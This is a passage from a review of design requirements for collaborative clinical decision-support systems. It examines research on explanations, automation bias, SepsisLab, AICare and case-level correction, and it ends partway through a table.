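# Design requirements for collaborative clinical decision-support systems

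## What clinical decision support is, and why explanations were not enough

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific information, warnings or advice while they are making a decision. The decision may be a diagnosis, a prescription, a referral, or which patient on the ward to see first. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) traces rule-based programs of this sort to the late 1950s. Current systems draw on the electronic health record, which holds a patient's diagnoses, test results, treatments and notes, and display their output alongside the patient's data.

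Most of these tools fail once a clinic starts to use them. In *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues (2021) attribute the failures less to inaccurate output than to poor fit with clinical work and clinicians' expectations. Many researchers and regulators have focused instead on explaining the output, reasoning that clinicians will not rely on a model they cannot understand. An explanation accompanies the output and shows why the model produced it, for example by ranking the inputs that mattered most. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic available for clinicians to review.

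Explanations can help clinicians see why a model went wrong, but they do not give clinicians a way to correct it.

### Three kinds of system

Rule-based alerts apply rules that people have written. For example, when a doctor prescribes ibuprofen for a patient who already takes the blood thinner warfarin, a box appears warning that the combination raises the risk of bleeding. The rule is its own explanation, so clinicians usually complain about the timing of these alerts, not their opacity. Jacobs and colleagues point to studies in which clinicians ignored or overrode (dismissed or acted against) alerts that arrived at a bad moment. Rule-based systems are still common. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 intensive-care clinicians in Australia for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. Eleven had used some kind of decision support, none of it driven by AI, and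 the other three worked with paper charts.

A machine-learned risk score comes from a model that has learned statistical patterns from past patients' records. The tool in the Australian interviews, a typical example, predicts up to eight hours ahead which hospital patients' vital signs will set off the ward's early-warning system, and shows a nurse or doctor a list of the patients at risk. Nobody wrote the rule that connects the inputs to the score. The rule may be spread over hundreds of decision trees or many thousands of numerical weights. Image classifiers that estimate the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray are the same kind of model.

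The newest kind is the assistant built on a large language model, a model trained on text that can answer questions in conversation. A doctor types a short summary of a breathless patient with swollen ankles and asks for a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the patient's findings. The assistant lists several conditions with a reason for each, and the doctor can ask follow-up questions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes such models as increasingly common in clinical work and notes that earlier evaluations mostly checked whether the suggested diagnosis was right, not how the reasons influenced the physician. The reasons are easier to read than a chart of numbers, but they are generated text, like the diagnosis, and may not describe the computation that produced it.

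Some systems combine more than one kind of decision support. GutGPT, which is included in Gambetti and colleagues' survey, joins a language model to a conventional risk model for gastrointestinal bleeding, so clinicians can get the prediction and the reasons for it in words.

### Feature rankings and heat maps

Some models need no separate explanation. A clinician can follow a small decision tree from top to bottom, or see from the coefficients of a linear model how much each input counts. Neural networks and large ensembles of trees do not allow this, so researchers explain them with post-hoc methods, which they apply after training without changing the model.

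SHAP is the most common method for explaining scores built on vital signs, laboratory values and other tabular data. It uses the Shapley value, which game theorists developed to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. SHAP divides the gap between a patient's score and the average score among the patient's data in the same way. In an invented case with two inputs, the average patient has a 10% risk of deterioration. The model would estimate this patient's risk at 22% given only her breathing rate, 14% given only her blood pressure, and 30% given both. Breathing rate adds 12 percentage points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, an average of 14. Blood pressure adds 4 or 8, an average of 6. Together they account for the 20-point gap between her risk and the average. With dozens of inputs, SHAP averages over all the orders in which they could come, usually by approximation,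 and the screen shows the three or so largest contributions as bars.

LIME, an alternative to SHAP, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs each through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights are the explanation, and they hold only for patients much like this one. Because SHAP and LIME define an input's contribution differently, they can rank the same inputs differently for the same prediction. Researchers call this the disagreement problem.

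Either ranking shows a clinician which inputs pushed this patient's score up or down, and can help them spot a wrong or irrelevant value. It does not show that an input causes the illness, or that changing the input would lower the risk. For example, a long hospital stay may raise the score because sicker patients stay longer.

For images, the corresponding explanation is a heat map. The usual image model, a convolutional neural network, passes an X-ray through layers of small filters. Each filter in a late layer produces a coarse grid with high values wherever its pattern occurs. A method called Grad-CAM measures how much the score for, say, pneumonia would change if the values in each grid rose. It weights each grid by that sensitivity, adds the weighted grids together and overlays the sum on the X-ray as colour. The University of Michigan's engineering school has published an example from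 a reasonably accurate model, in which the highlighted areas lie in clinically important parts of the lung.

A heat map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not what about that part mattered. Colour over the lower left lung could equally mean that the model responded to fluid, an old scar or a monitoring lead taped to the chest. A radiologist can still use the map to notice colour in an area that should not affect the diagnosis.

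### What clinicians have said about explanations

Gambetti and colleagues searched three databases for studies since 2017 that evaluated a clinical system's explanations with people, not only with metrics. They kept 31 from highly ranked conferences and journals. Clinicians' overall perception was positive in 20 of these studies and neutral in the other 11.

The studies behind that verdict are small. The median had about 16 participants, and only nine had 30 or more. Sixteen relied on surveys alone, and many tested a system that the same researchers had developed. Researchers asked clinicians for their views before building the system in only 12 studies. A favourable rating in such a study shows that clinicians liked seeing the explanation, but not whether it improved their decisions. Several of the 31 studies examined clinicians' decisions or performance directly. Matthiesen and colleagues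 (2021) used LIME to explain a prediction of ventricular fibrillation, a lethal heart rhythm. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence but changed no clinical decisions. Chanda and colleagues (2024) gave Grad-CAM heat maps to clinicians diagnosing melanoma in the largest of the studies, with 116 participants. Confidence and trust increased, but diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve. Gombolay and colleagues (2024) compared several explanation formats in neurology and found that clinicians who considered the output more explainable tended to perform worse.

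Participants also asked for information that a feature ranking does not provide. Practitioners in a diabetes study by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2023) found SHAP charts too complex and preferred plain bar charts that compared the patient with similar patients, together with suggestions for action. They also valued counterfactual explanations, which show a change in the inputs that would alter the prediction. In another diabetes system, a first stage that cited existing treatment policies was easier to understand than the machine-learned stages, with or without SHAP. Bienefeld and colleagues (2023), working with 112 clinicians and developers on a tool for patients with bleeding around the brain, found that developers wanted explanations to show how the model worked, while clinicians wanted to know whether its output made medical sense.

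Rahman and colleagues explored the reasons further in interviews between February and July 2024. Seven doctors and seven nurses each spent 45 to 60 minutes discussing their views and two worked scenarios from the eight-hour deterioration tool. In both scenarios the prediction was right, and the screen showed the top three factors from each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's three factors did. For the other patient, both methods found the right factor but ranked it differently.

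The conflict between methods hardly troubled the participants. They treated the alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and 12 of the 14 said that an explanation should lead to a review in light of everything else they knew. Six trusted an accurate prediction more than an accurate explanation. One senior nurse said she would take an alert seriously even with a poor explanation, since finding the cause was the staff's job. But every prediction in the scenarios was correct, so no clinician had to use a doubtful explanation to catch a doubtful alert. Rahman and colleagues list plausible but conflicting predictions as a topic for further research.

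Rahman and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that explanations matter most when a clinician is deciding whether to trust a new tool, and matter less as experience with it accumulates. This is best taken as what clinicians expect to happen, because the study interviewed each clinician once, about a prototype, and followed nobody over time. Eleven participants said that repeated exposure and consistent performance build trust, but only two mentioned a clinician's level of experience as affecting the need for explanation. The conclusion is still plausible, since an explanation is one of the few signs that a tool might be useful before anyone has used it, and after months on the ward its record of right and wrong alerts is better evidence.

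Agreement with the clinician's own view also strongly influenced trust. Twelve participants connected the two, and a senior neonatal doctor preferred one of the two methods because it fitted his or her "ground truth". This is a natural way to judge a colleague, but it means that a clinician may find an explanation convincing because it repeats what they already believed, right or wrong.

### A test with a biased model

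Regulators have hoped that explanations would let clinicians catch a model's errors. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study using written cases. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read about patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

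Participants first assessed two cases unaided, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. They then assessed six cases with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for instance, gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the predictions alone (231 people) or with heat maps on the X-rays (226 people).

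| What participants saw | Change from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The biased model hurt participants' performance far more than the standard model helped it. This is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's advice when it is wrong. Heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so a modest protective effect is possible. On these figures, though, the effect is not large enough to undo the damage, since participants who saw the biased model with its heat maps still did clearly worse than they had with no model.

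According to Malcom and Smith, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use that clue, a clinician had to see that the colour lay over bone, realise that thin bone goes with old age, and conclude that the prediction reflected the patient's age more than their lungs. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, similarly said that the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Few people will make all those inferences in the middle of a case, and the participants had little or no training in how such models fail.

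The trial's result may not generalise to clinical practice, because participants read cases on a screen and had no patient to re-examine. It also does not automatically extend to a ranked list of laboratory values or a language model's written reasons, because the models were image classifiers from 2022 and heat maps were the only explanation provided. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for saliency maps, which are closely related to heat maps. In that experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a prediction, then with a prediction and a saliency map. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% when the map was added. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, even though the map came last and any benefit from practice would have counted in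 its favour.

### What explanations do achieve

Some evidence does favor explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' trial, the largest improvement over baseline came from the accurate model with heat maps. Gambetti and colleagues report that surgical risk scores listing the three leading factors improved physicians' own classification of risk by 12% for kidney injury and 16% for intensive care admission. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also reports a gain, although the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. Any explanation that persuades people to follow advice will look good in such a study, even though the same explanation would do harm if the advice were wrong.

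One counter-example to the trial with the biased model comes from Ellenrieder and colleagues (2023), who had radiologists work with a strong or a weak model for detecting cancer, with or without highlighted image regions as explanations. Radiologists who used the weak model without explanations learned false lessons from it, and explanations reduced that effect. With the strong model, explanations increased what radiologists learned. So explanations can sometimes help specialists avoid being misled by a poor model. The results may differ from those of Jabbour and colleagues' trial partly because radiologists interpret images for a living and the hospital generalists in that trial do not.

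The format of an explanation also affects how people respond to it. Hur and colleagues (2025) showed 63 surgeons and physicians a prediction of how much blood an operation would require, in three versions: the result alone, with a SHAP chart, and with both the chart and an explanation in clinical terms. Trust, satisfaction and acceptance were highest when the clinical explanation was included. The most rigorous experiment in the imaging review randomly assigned 118 people, who were not medical experts, to one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactual images led to better understanding and higher trust and satisfaction than two forms of feature attribution.

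These studies suggest that explanations make an accurate system easier to accept and learn from, and give an attentive specialist some chance of noticing an error. They help least where the stakes are highest, when a busy generalist sees a confident but wrong prediction. In nearly all of the studies, a clinician who noticed an error could only disregard the output.

### What primary-care clinicians asked for instead

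Jacobs and colleagues had developed a broader list of requirements in 2021 by studying antidepressant selection, a decision that depends heavily on the patient. Guidelines offer little help in choosing among the drugs, and about a third of patients with major depression do not recover fully even after trying four medication treatments. In the United States, most of these decisions happen in primary-care appointments that last about 20 minutes.

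The researchers built a prototype that estimated the probability that a patient would stay on the same drug for at least three months and the probability that the patient would stop treatment early. It showed a feature-importance chart to explain these risk scores. It also recommended drugs using rules that two specialists in psychiatric medication had written, such as a preference for bupropion in a patient who concentrates poorly. Ten primary-care clinicians discussed this version in 30-minute sessions. The researchers then revised it, and eight clinicians, four of them from the first round, tried the revision on a realistic case.

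The clinicians barely mentioned trust until the interviewers asked about it. They had no time to decide whether to believe a model for each patient. They expected to make that decision once, based on clinical trials and colleagues' experience. One called the features in the explanation chart "a little random" and could not see how they would change the treatment. In the revision, the researchers replaced the chart with a link to a page on how they had validated the model.

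Every clinician described choosing an antidepressant as a joint decision with the patient, but the health record has no place for preferences such as being willing to tolerate nausea but not weight gain. The clinicians wanted to add such preferences to the system and show the patient the result. The revised prototype therefore let them switch conditions on and off, which updated the list of favourable drugs. One clinician added poor concentration to the case, saw that bupropion remained suitable, and called the feature "super helpful". Others wanted to add pregnancy and suicidality, which the prototype did not cover. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that such a tool should have several users, including the patient, although they had interviewed only clinicians.

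Clinicians also did not know what to do with a score that came without a next step. A high risk of early dropout made sense to them once they could tie it to something their clinic already did, such as an earlier follow-up visit or a phone call from the pharmacist. The score for staying on a drug was not tied to any such action, and one clinician feared that it would lead colleagues to neglect patients who looked stable but were suffering side effects at home.

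Clinicians had the most difficulty when the prototype's output conflicted with their training. It gave a high dropout risk to a middle-aged woman whom one doctor considered a routine case, and it rated some drugs that participants would rarely prescribe as acceptable. A few clinicians reconsidered the patient, but most dropped the recommendation. They wanted explanations almost only in these cases, and they asked about causes they could act on rather than a ranking of features. For example, they wanted to know whether similar patients stop treatment because of side effects or because the drug does not work. Jacobs and colleagues proposed explanations on demand that show where and why a recommendation departs from the current guideline. They had no working version of this, and the study included only 14 clinicians from one academic medical centre. It is valuable because it shows concretely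 how clinicians try to put information into a system as well as get it out.

### Collaboration and its requirements

A clinician collaborates with a decision-support system, rather than just using it, when two conditions are met: information flows both ways, and what the clinician contributes can change the outcome. The outcome may be the output for the current patient, the model's output for later patients, or a team's decision. A heat map fails the first condition because it only gives information to the clinician, and a comment box that nobody reads fails the second. An override on its own is a borderline case because it changes what happens to the patient, but the system receives no reason and will produce the same output for the next similar patient. The switches in the antidepressant prototype meet both conditions on a small scale.

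A clinical decision-support system should help with the steps before a decision, such as choosing the next test, because clinicians have more to contribute while the question is still open. Interviews about SepsisLab, a sepsis-prediction tool, led its developers toward this approach. Clinicians also need case-level correction, which changes the output for one patient but not the model. When the same error recurs, they need model-level correction, which changes the model and affects future patients.

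Corrections include only what people manage to express, so a system also needs a way to capture expert knowledge that is missing from the record. Nine of the 14 intensive-care clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study wanted the system to take in information beyond physiological data, such as a patient's history and other illnesses. In children's wards, some of the missing information comes from parents.

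A system that learns from several clinicians needs a procedure for cases on which they disagree, and a team needs a safeguard against deferring to a score just because it is a number. One junior doctor in the Australian interviews feared that such tools would become "bargaining chips" between colleagues. Disagreement between a clinician and the system needs a separate procedure, because either may be right and because clinicians often accept one part of a recommendation and reject another. Sivaraman and colleagues (2023) saw this partial acceptance when 24 intensive-care clinicians worked with an AI system for sepsis treatment.

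Feedback that can change a model can also damage it, so someone must test each update before it reaches patients. The last requirement, which applies to all the others, is evidence from trials that the two-way exchange improves decisions and care, not only clinicians' sense of being heard.

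## Helping with the steps before the decision

Before deciding whether to treat, gather more data or wait, a clinician forms hypotheses about what may be wrong, examines the patient and orders tests, and then checks the hypotheses against the results. Most risk scores and alerts contribute at the decision itself, by giving a conclusion that the clinician can accept or reject. A system could help with the earlier steps by suggesting a diagnosis that the clinician has not considered, or by showing which missing test result would do most to settle the diagnosis.

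Sepsis shows why the earlier steps matter. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and it can kill within hours. A blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours to give a result. Clinicians therefore have to act before they have the information they want, and their hardest work is deciding what to suspect and what to find out next.

### What clinicians said about an existing sepsis score

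For *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed five physicians and one nurse from the same hospital about the sepsis tool in Epic, a widely used electronic health record. All six ignored the tool, which calculates a risk score from the patient's record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

Their first complaint was that it came too late. When a patient arrives in the emergency department, the record holds few vital signs or laboratory results for a model to work from. One emergency physician estimated that a department relying on the tool would be three to four hours behind its own doctors. She and a colleague described alerts that appeared after they had diagnosed sepsis and begun treatment. False alarms were also common, and hospital policy required staff to respond to every alert. A nurse could record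 that treatment had started or that a physician knew, or silence the alert for a short time before it fired again.

The clinicians could not interpret the score either, because an obvious case sometimes scored lower than a doubtful one. The tool listed how much each factor contributed, but so deep in the interface that only one of the six clinicians knew about it. Five said they did not know what to do after seeing a high or low score.

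Zhang and colleagues argue that a better algorithm or screen could fix the tool's lateness, errors and missing explanations. They see a deeper problem, which is that the tool focuses on the final decision, and clinicians regard that decision as their own responsibility. One participant said that a score of 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but that a simple reminder to consider sepsis would prompt some thought. Another wanted help with "knowing what to order and when".

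The interviews cannot show which of these problems mattered most. Clinicians would have good reason to ignore a late and often mistaken score whichever step it was meant to support, and nobody offered these six a prompt and accurate one. Still, the request for help with ordering tests is specific enough to build from. Zhang and colleagues drew five design strategies from the interviews:

1. Forecast the patient's future risk, so that the information arrives in time.
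2. Put an explanation where clinicians will find it.
3. Suggest something the clinician can do, such as ordering a particular laboratory test.
4. Show how uncertain the forecast is as well as the risk score.
5. Support the forming and testing of hypotheses, and leave the final decision to the clinician.

### How SepsisLab chooses a test

The researchers applied these strategies in their prototype, SepsisLab. Its core is a neural network that processes a patient's vital signs and laboratory results in chronological order, along with age, medical history and other background information. The network can start with very little data. It outputs *p*, the probability that the patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. A graph shows the patient's past risk as a solid line and the forecast as a dashed one.

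A newly arrived patient may have no laboratory results. SepsisLab assumes that the missing values follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, estimates that distribution, and draws many sets of plausible values from it. The network calculates a risk for each set. The more these risks differ, the more the forecast depends on the missing results. SepsisLab measures the spread by the standard deviation of the risks, *U*, and shows clinicians the uncertainty as a grey band around the line on the graph.

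SepsisLab uses a different measure, Shannon entropy, to decide whether to recommend more tests:

*e* = −*p* log(*p*) − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

Entropy is highest when the predicted risk of sepsis is 50%. With base-2 logarithms, each half of the formula gives 0.5 at *p* = 0.5, so *e* = 1. At *p* = 0.9, the halves give about 0.137 and 0.332, so *e* is about 0.47. (Natural logarithms give totals of 0.69 and 0.33, in the same proportion.) A 10% risk has the same entropy as a 90% risk because the predictions are equally confident, the first that sepsis will not develop and the second that it will.

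SepsisLab recommends further tests when *e* passes a threshold the developers set. A lower threshold leads to more recommendations. With base-2 logarithms, a threshold of 0.9 would limit them to patients with a risk between about 32% and 68%, while 0.47 would extend them to patients with a risk between about 10% and 90%.

The last step is to choose the tests. For each missing test, SepsisLab draws 500 plausible results. It treats each result as known, resamples the other missing values, and measures the new spread of risks. The average of the 500 spreads is *U*ᵢ, the uncertainty expected to remain after test *i*. The best test has the largest expected reduction, *U* − *U*ᵢ.

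Suppose there are only two draws instead of 500, and a patient's risks currently have a standard deviation of 0.20. A low value for lactate, a blood marker of poor oxygen supply, would reduce the standard deviation to 0.10, and a high value would reduce it to 0.14. The average is 0.12, so a lactate test would be expected to reduce the standard deviation by 0.08. If a white blood cell count would reduce it by only 0.03, to 0.17, lactate would rank first.

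The screen lists the five highest-ranked tests. A clinician can select one or more and see, in red, how the forecast and its band are expected to change. When the results come back, the network recalculates the risk, and the clinician can revise the hypothesis or decide.

The system uses entropy to trigger a recommendation but a different measure to rank the tests. Entropy depends only on *p*, so it is highest for a patient with a 50% risk, even if every result is in the record and no test is left to reduce it. A patient with an estimated risk of 90% might get no recommendation even if the sampled risks vary widely. The ranking formula also omits a test's cost, its burden on the patient and the time the laboratory needs. A narrower forecast helps only if it could change what the clinician does. If a doctor would give antibiotics at any risk above 60%, a test that narrows the range from 70–95%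 to 80–90% would not change that decision.

### What the SepsisLab evaluation measured

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III, a database of past intensive-care records. They report the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.79 with all laboratory results hidden and 0.90 with all of them visible. When SepsisLab could reveal the 9.6% of results it ranked as most useful, the network's score rose from 0.79 to 0.89. Three simpler kinds of model also improved, by 0.06 to 0.08.

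So a few well-chosen results may provide most of the information needed for this forecast. But the comparison did not include the same number of tests picked at random or by a doctor, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from SepsisLab's choices. The experiment was also limited to results already in the records, from tests that a clinician had thought worth ordering. On a real ward, the system might recommend a test that nobody would otherwise have ordered.

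The same six clinicians then tried the prototype in sessions of about 30 minutes, thinking aloud as they looked through records from ten past patients, five of whom had developed sepsis. All six liked the forecast and the recommended tests. Two said the new design eased their sense of competing with the AI because it left the decision to them. One of them said he would order whatever tests the model needed. His acceptance is welcome, but his comment also suggests that a clinician could order blood tests just to give the model data, without asking whether the patient needs them. Zhang and colleagues also mention the danger of overdependence.

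These are weak grounds for expecting better care. The clinicians were judging a prototype designed to address their own complaints, the prototype was not connected to a live health record, and the study did not measure their diagnoses or patient outcomes.

### AICare: examining a forecast instead of receiving it

A later study, *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026), measured more of what clinicians do with such a system. It tested AICare with 16 clinicians at three hospital sites in China. Thirteen worked in kidney medicine and estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year. The other three were obstetricians, who estimated the risk of premature birth in pregnancies with more than one baby.

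AICare mainly helps clinicians test hypotheses. It graphs the patient's risk across all past visits, so a clinician can see when it began to rise. A list beside the graph ranks factors by their importance to the prediction, like the explanations in the previous section, but here the clinician can select a factor and plot its history over the risk curve. A doctor who suspects that falling albumin (a blood protein) explains a patient's decline can check whether the two moved together. A large language model adds a short written summary, and another view compares the patient's values with those of other patients.

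Each participant assessed ten cases, five with AICare and five with a static summary of the same record. The order varied between participants.

| Measure | Participants | Without AICare | With AICare | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (0–100) | 16 | 47.5 | 41.6 | .023 |
| Confidence (1–5) | 16 | 3.29 | 3.71 | .018 |
| Seconds per case | 12 | 113 | 118 | .774 |
| Correct assessments | 8 | 62.5% | 72.5% | .619 |

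In the study by Zhu and colleagues, clinicians found the work easier and felt more confident in their answers, but their accuracy showed no reliable change. That comparison included only eight clinicians, so a real benefit or harm could have gone undetected. The added confidence may not be a benefit, since errors are harder to catch when confidence grows faster than accuracy. The static summary used for comparison lacked both interactive charts and predictions, so the charts alone may have reduced the workload.

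In screen recordings of 12 clinicians using AICare, the nine seniors inspected points on the risk curve more than three times as often as the three juniors and moved between the historical and current views about four times as often. The seniors took somewhat longer per case with AICare than without it, while the juniors were about a third faster, but neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues conclude that seniors used the system to challenge the model's reasoning and that juniors used it to help organise their own.

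A more worrying explanation is that the juniors checked less because they accepted more of AICare's output. With AICare, seniors' accuracy rose from 56% to 80%, while juniors' accuracy fell from 73% to 60%. The comparison included only five seniors and three juniors, so these differences could easily be due to chance. They are still a reason to test future systems separately on inexperienced staff, who may skip the step the system is supposed to support.

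In the interviews, two physicians could check AICare's claims because the screen showed the evidence beside each claim. One attending physician, who usually looked at albumin and potassium, said that the model's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking" and would send her to the research literature. A chief physician found that the written summary had flagged a digestive disease when the record's value for it was zero, and concluded that a doctor cannot trust a system that contradicts common sense. Participants also wanted AICare to suggest specific follow-up tests, which SepsisLab was built to do.

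### Which information changes a clinician's thinking

SepsisLab and AICare each combine several kinds of information, so their evaluations do not show which kind helped. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) divided such screens into reasoning cues, which they define as single pieces of AI-derived information that can influence how someone reasons toward a decision. They built eight cues for treating sepsis, where the difficult choices are how much intravenous fluid to give, whether to use vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and when to remove excess fluid with diuretics.

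To produce the cues, a model searched past records for the 100 patients most similar to the current one. Two cues described the case, one by its typical features and one by its unusual ones. Others showed the patient's risk, whether that risk differed between treatment plans, how often clinicians had chosen a plan for similar patients, and whether most had chosen the same one. Of the last two, one mentioned a possible plan and the other recommended one.

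The researchers observed six intensive-care teams on their rounds and then asked 25 fellows, physicians in advanced specialist training, to think aloud about four complicated cases. Each fellow had AI information for three of the four cases. They identified eleven ways in which this information influenced reasoning, only one of which was accepting a recommendation.

Naming an option could put it in a clinician's mind. For one man whose breathing was worsening, 12 of the 19 fellows who saw the AI mention diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who saw no AI. Nine of the 12 gave them. For another patient, the unusual-features cue flagged a history of heart-valve disease, which is a reason not to give much fluid, but a recent scan in her notes showed no current valve disease. The cue helped four of the five fellows who saw it test whether the disease still limited how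 much fluid she could have. They looked for further evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved, and judged that she could tolerate more fluid.

A middling risk score could encourage clinicians to gather more data. One fellow saw that a patient had about an even chance of needing vasopressors and decided to give her a small dose of fluid to see how she responded. Learning that a choice was rare prompted second thoughts, as when a fellow saw that almost nobody had combined stopping fluids with giving diuretics in similar patients. The researchers observed no influence from the list of typical features, the cue most like an ordinary feature explanation.

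Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure whether the cues led to better decisions, so these effects are not necessarily improvements. For the man whose case led nine fellows to diuretics, his actual clinicians' recorded decision was to withhold fluids and continue vasopressors, and we cannot tell from the study which course was better for him. A cue can make clinicians consider a bad option in the same way as a good one.

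Clinicians were clearer about when they wanted cues. They saw little use for them in decisions that guidelines already settle, such as starting antibiotics when sepsis is first suspected, except as confirmation. They were more interested where practice varies and evidence is thin, such as when to withdraw treatments from a recovering patient. They also wanted to form their own impression of the case before seeing the AI's description of it. One said, "I still want to look through first myself". (Trials have compared who should give an opinion first, and a later section reports them.)

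That preference complicates the case for early support. A system meant to help clinicians form hypotheses has to provide information early enough to widen the range of hypotheses they consider, but they may find that information intrusive if they have not yet looked at the patient. The fellows' comments suggest a compromise in which the system withholds descriptions of the case until there is a reason to look again, such as a new trend in the data or a patient who is not improving.

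### Timing and fit with the work

Information can also support the right step but never reach the person taking it. Yang, Steinfeld and Zimmerman (2019), in *Unremarkable AI*, encountered this problem in decisions about implanting heart pumps, which can extend the lives of people with end-stage heart failure, though some patients die soon after the implant. In earlier fieldwork, senior physicians made many of these decisions in corridors and on ward rounds, away from any computer. They considered most cases routine and felt no need for computational help, so they would not have used a tool they had to open themselves.

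The researchers chose the weekly meeting where the whole team discusses candidates for a pump, because the decision-makers and a computer were already in the same room. They designed software to fill in the meeting's slides from the patient's record, with a small survival forecast in the top right corner. People could pass over the forecast if it agreed with the team's view, but if it disagreed, everyone would see the conflict and the discussion might slow down. The software also saved staff the work of preparing slides, so they had a reason to use it whether or not they cared about the forecast.

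Yang and colleagues interviewed 17 members of heart-pump teams at three hospitals and presented the design at two hospitals' meetings. Nobody objected to having a forecast on the slides. One hospital had already tried something similar, with a nurse practitioner typing each patient's data into a published model. The team gave up after a year, when two journal articles reported that such predictions were badly calibrated. One clinician also complained about the amount of typing. Automatic data entry would remove the typing but would not fix poor calibration.

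The researchers could not determine whether the forecast slowed discussion only when it should. The hospitals would not allow them to show forecasts for real candidates, so they used invented patients, whom nobody in the room had examined or spoken to. Each presentation ended in a long silence, and the conversation then turned to the model's quality. The forecast also caused confusion because it estimated survival as if the operation took place that day, which almost never happens. One clinician who saw a forecast of 21 days after surgery asked whether the team could wait.

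Clinicians also asked which of the factors behind a forecast they could change before surgery. The model's output could not show them this, for the same reason that a feature ranking cannot. People who see a forecast before the decision is final will want help with what to do in the meantime, and even a well-timed forecast does not provide that on its own.

A system is harder to fit into clinicians' work when it is brought in from outside. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *"Brilliant AI Doctor" in Rural China*, studied a diagnostic system that all 18 rural clinics in a county near Beijing had received about six months earlier. They spent ten days observing clinical work and interviewed 22 clinicians at six of the clinics. The system did not suit the local setting or the order in which clinicians worked, and it had technical, usability and transparency problems. Even so, all 22 clinicians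 were positive about the future of such systems, especially as a doctor's assistant.

This evidence is more valuable than its age suggests because it comes from a system in daily use rather than a demonstration with selected cases. It is also a reason to temper enthusiasm for prototypes like SepsisLab, since clinicians can like the idea of an AI assistant but struggle with the one they have. Support for earlier steps depends even more on local conditions than a verdict does. A recommendation to measure lactate is useful only where staff can get the result in time, and a graph of past risk requires electronic records of past visits. Wang and colleagues note that such records are often limited in developing countries, particularly in rural areas.

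### The objection that clinicians already have too much information

Forecasts, uncertainty bands, test rankings and comparisons with other patients take time to read. The emergency physician in the SepsisLab interviews was already interrupted more than 20 times an hour, and another participant warned against showing too much at once. Several AICare users called its risk chart "messy" or "overwhelming" when it displayed many indicators together, and the system's average usability score was only 63.9 out of 100. In the study of reasoning cues, one fellow asked why he should have to look at treatment options that no reasonable doctor would choose.

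The objection is a fair criticism of these screens, but it does not show that clinicians are better off with only a score. AICare reduced reported workload despite its clutter, probably because the alternative was to reconstruct a patient's history from tables of numbers. A clinician who receives only a score still has to reconstruct that history. Information adds to the burden when it does not help with the step the clinician has reached.

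Zhu and colleagues propose showing information in layers. The first layer would show only the overall risk trend and the three main factors behind it, and the rest would appear when a clinician asked for it or when the system detected something abnormal. A participant in the SepsisLab study suggested a similar step-by-step display that follows the clinician's work. Zhang and colleagues add that nurses and physicians need different screens, because nurses decide whether to pass on an alert and physicians decide what to do about it.

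Clinicians may miss details placed in a second layer. The Epic tool's list of contributing factors was, in effect, a second layer, and five of the six clinicians never found it. The heart-pump forecast avoided this problem by appearing in the corner of a slide that everyone was already looking at. A designer who hides detail therefore needs a visible sign that there is more to open, such as a short note that one missing test could change the forecast. Neither the SepsisLab nor the AICare study compared a layered screen with a full one, so designers still need to test how much to show at first with the clinicians who will use the system.

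## Letting clinicians correct an output for one patient

A clinician who notices that a system is wrong about a patient often knows why. The blood pressure may have been mistyped, or the system may have labelled a fold of skin as a tumour. Case-level correction lets the clinician fix the cause and get a new output for that patient.

| What the clinician corrects | What the system recomputes | What stays the same |
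|---|---|---|
| An input, such as a mistyped blood pressure | The score or advice for this patient | The model |
| The outline of an organ or tumour on a scan | The outline and any measurements based on it | The scan and, usually, the model |
| What counts as similar in a search for past cases | The list of past cases | The model and the stored cases |
| An intermediate finding, such as a bone spur | The diagnosis | The image, the other findings and the model |

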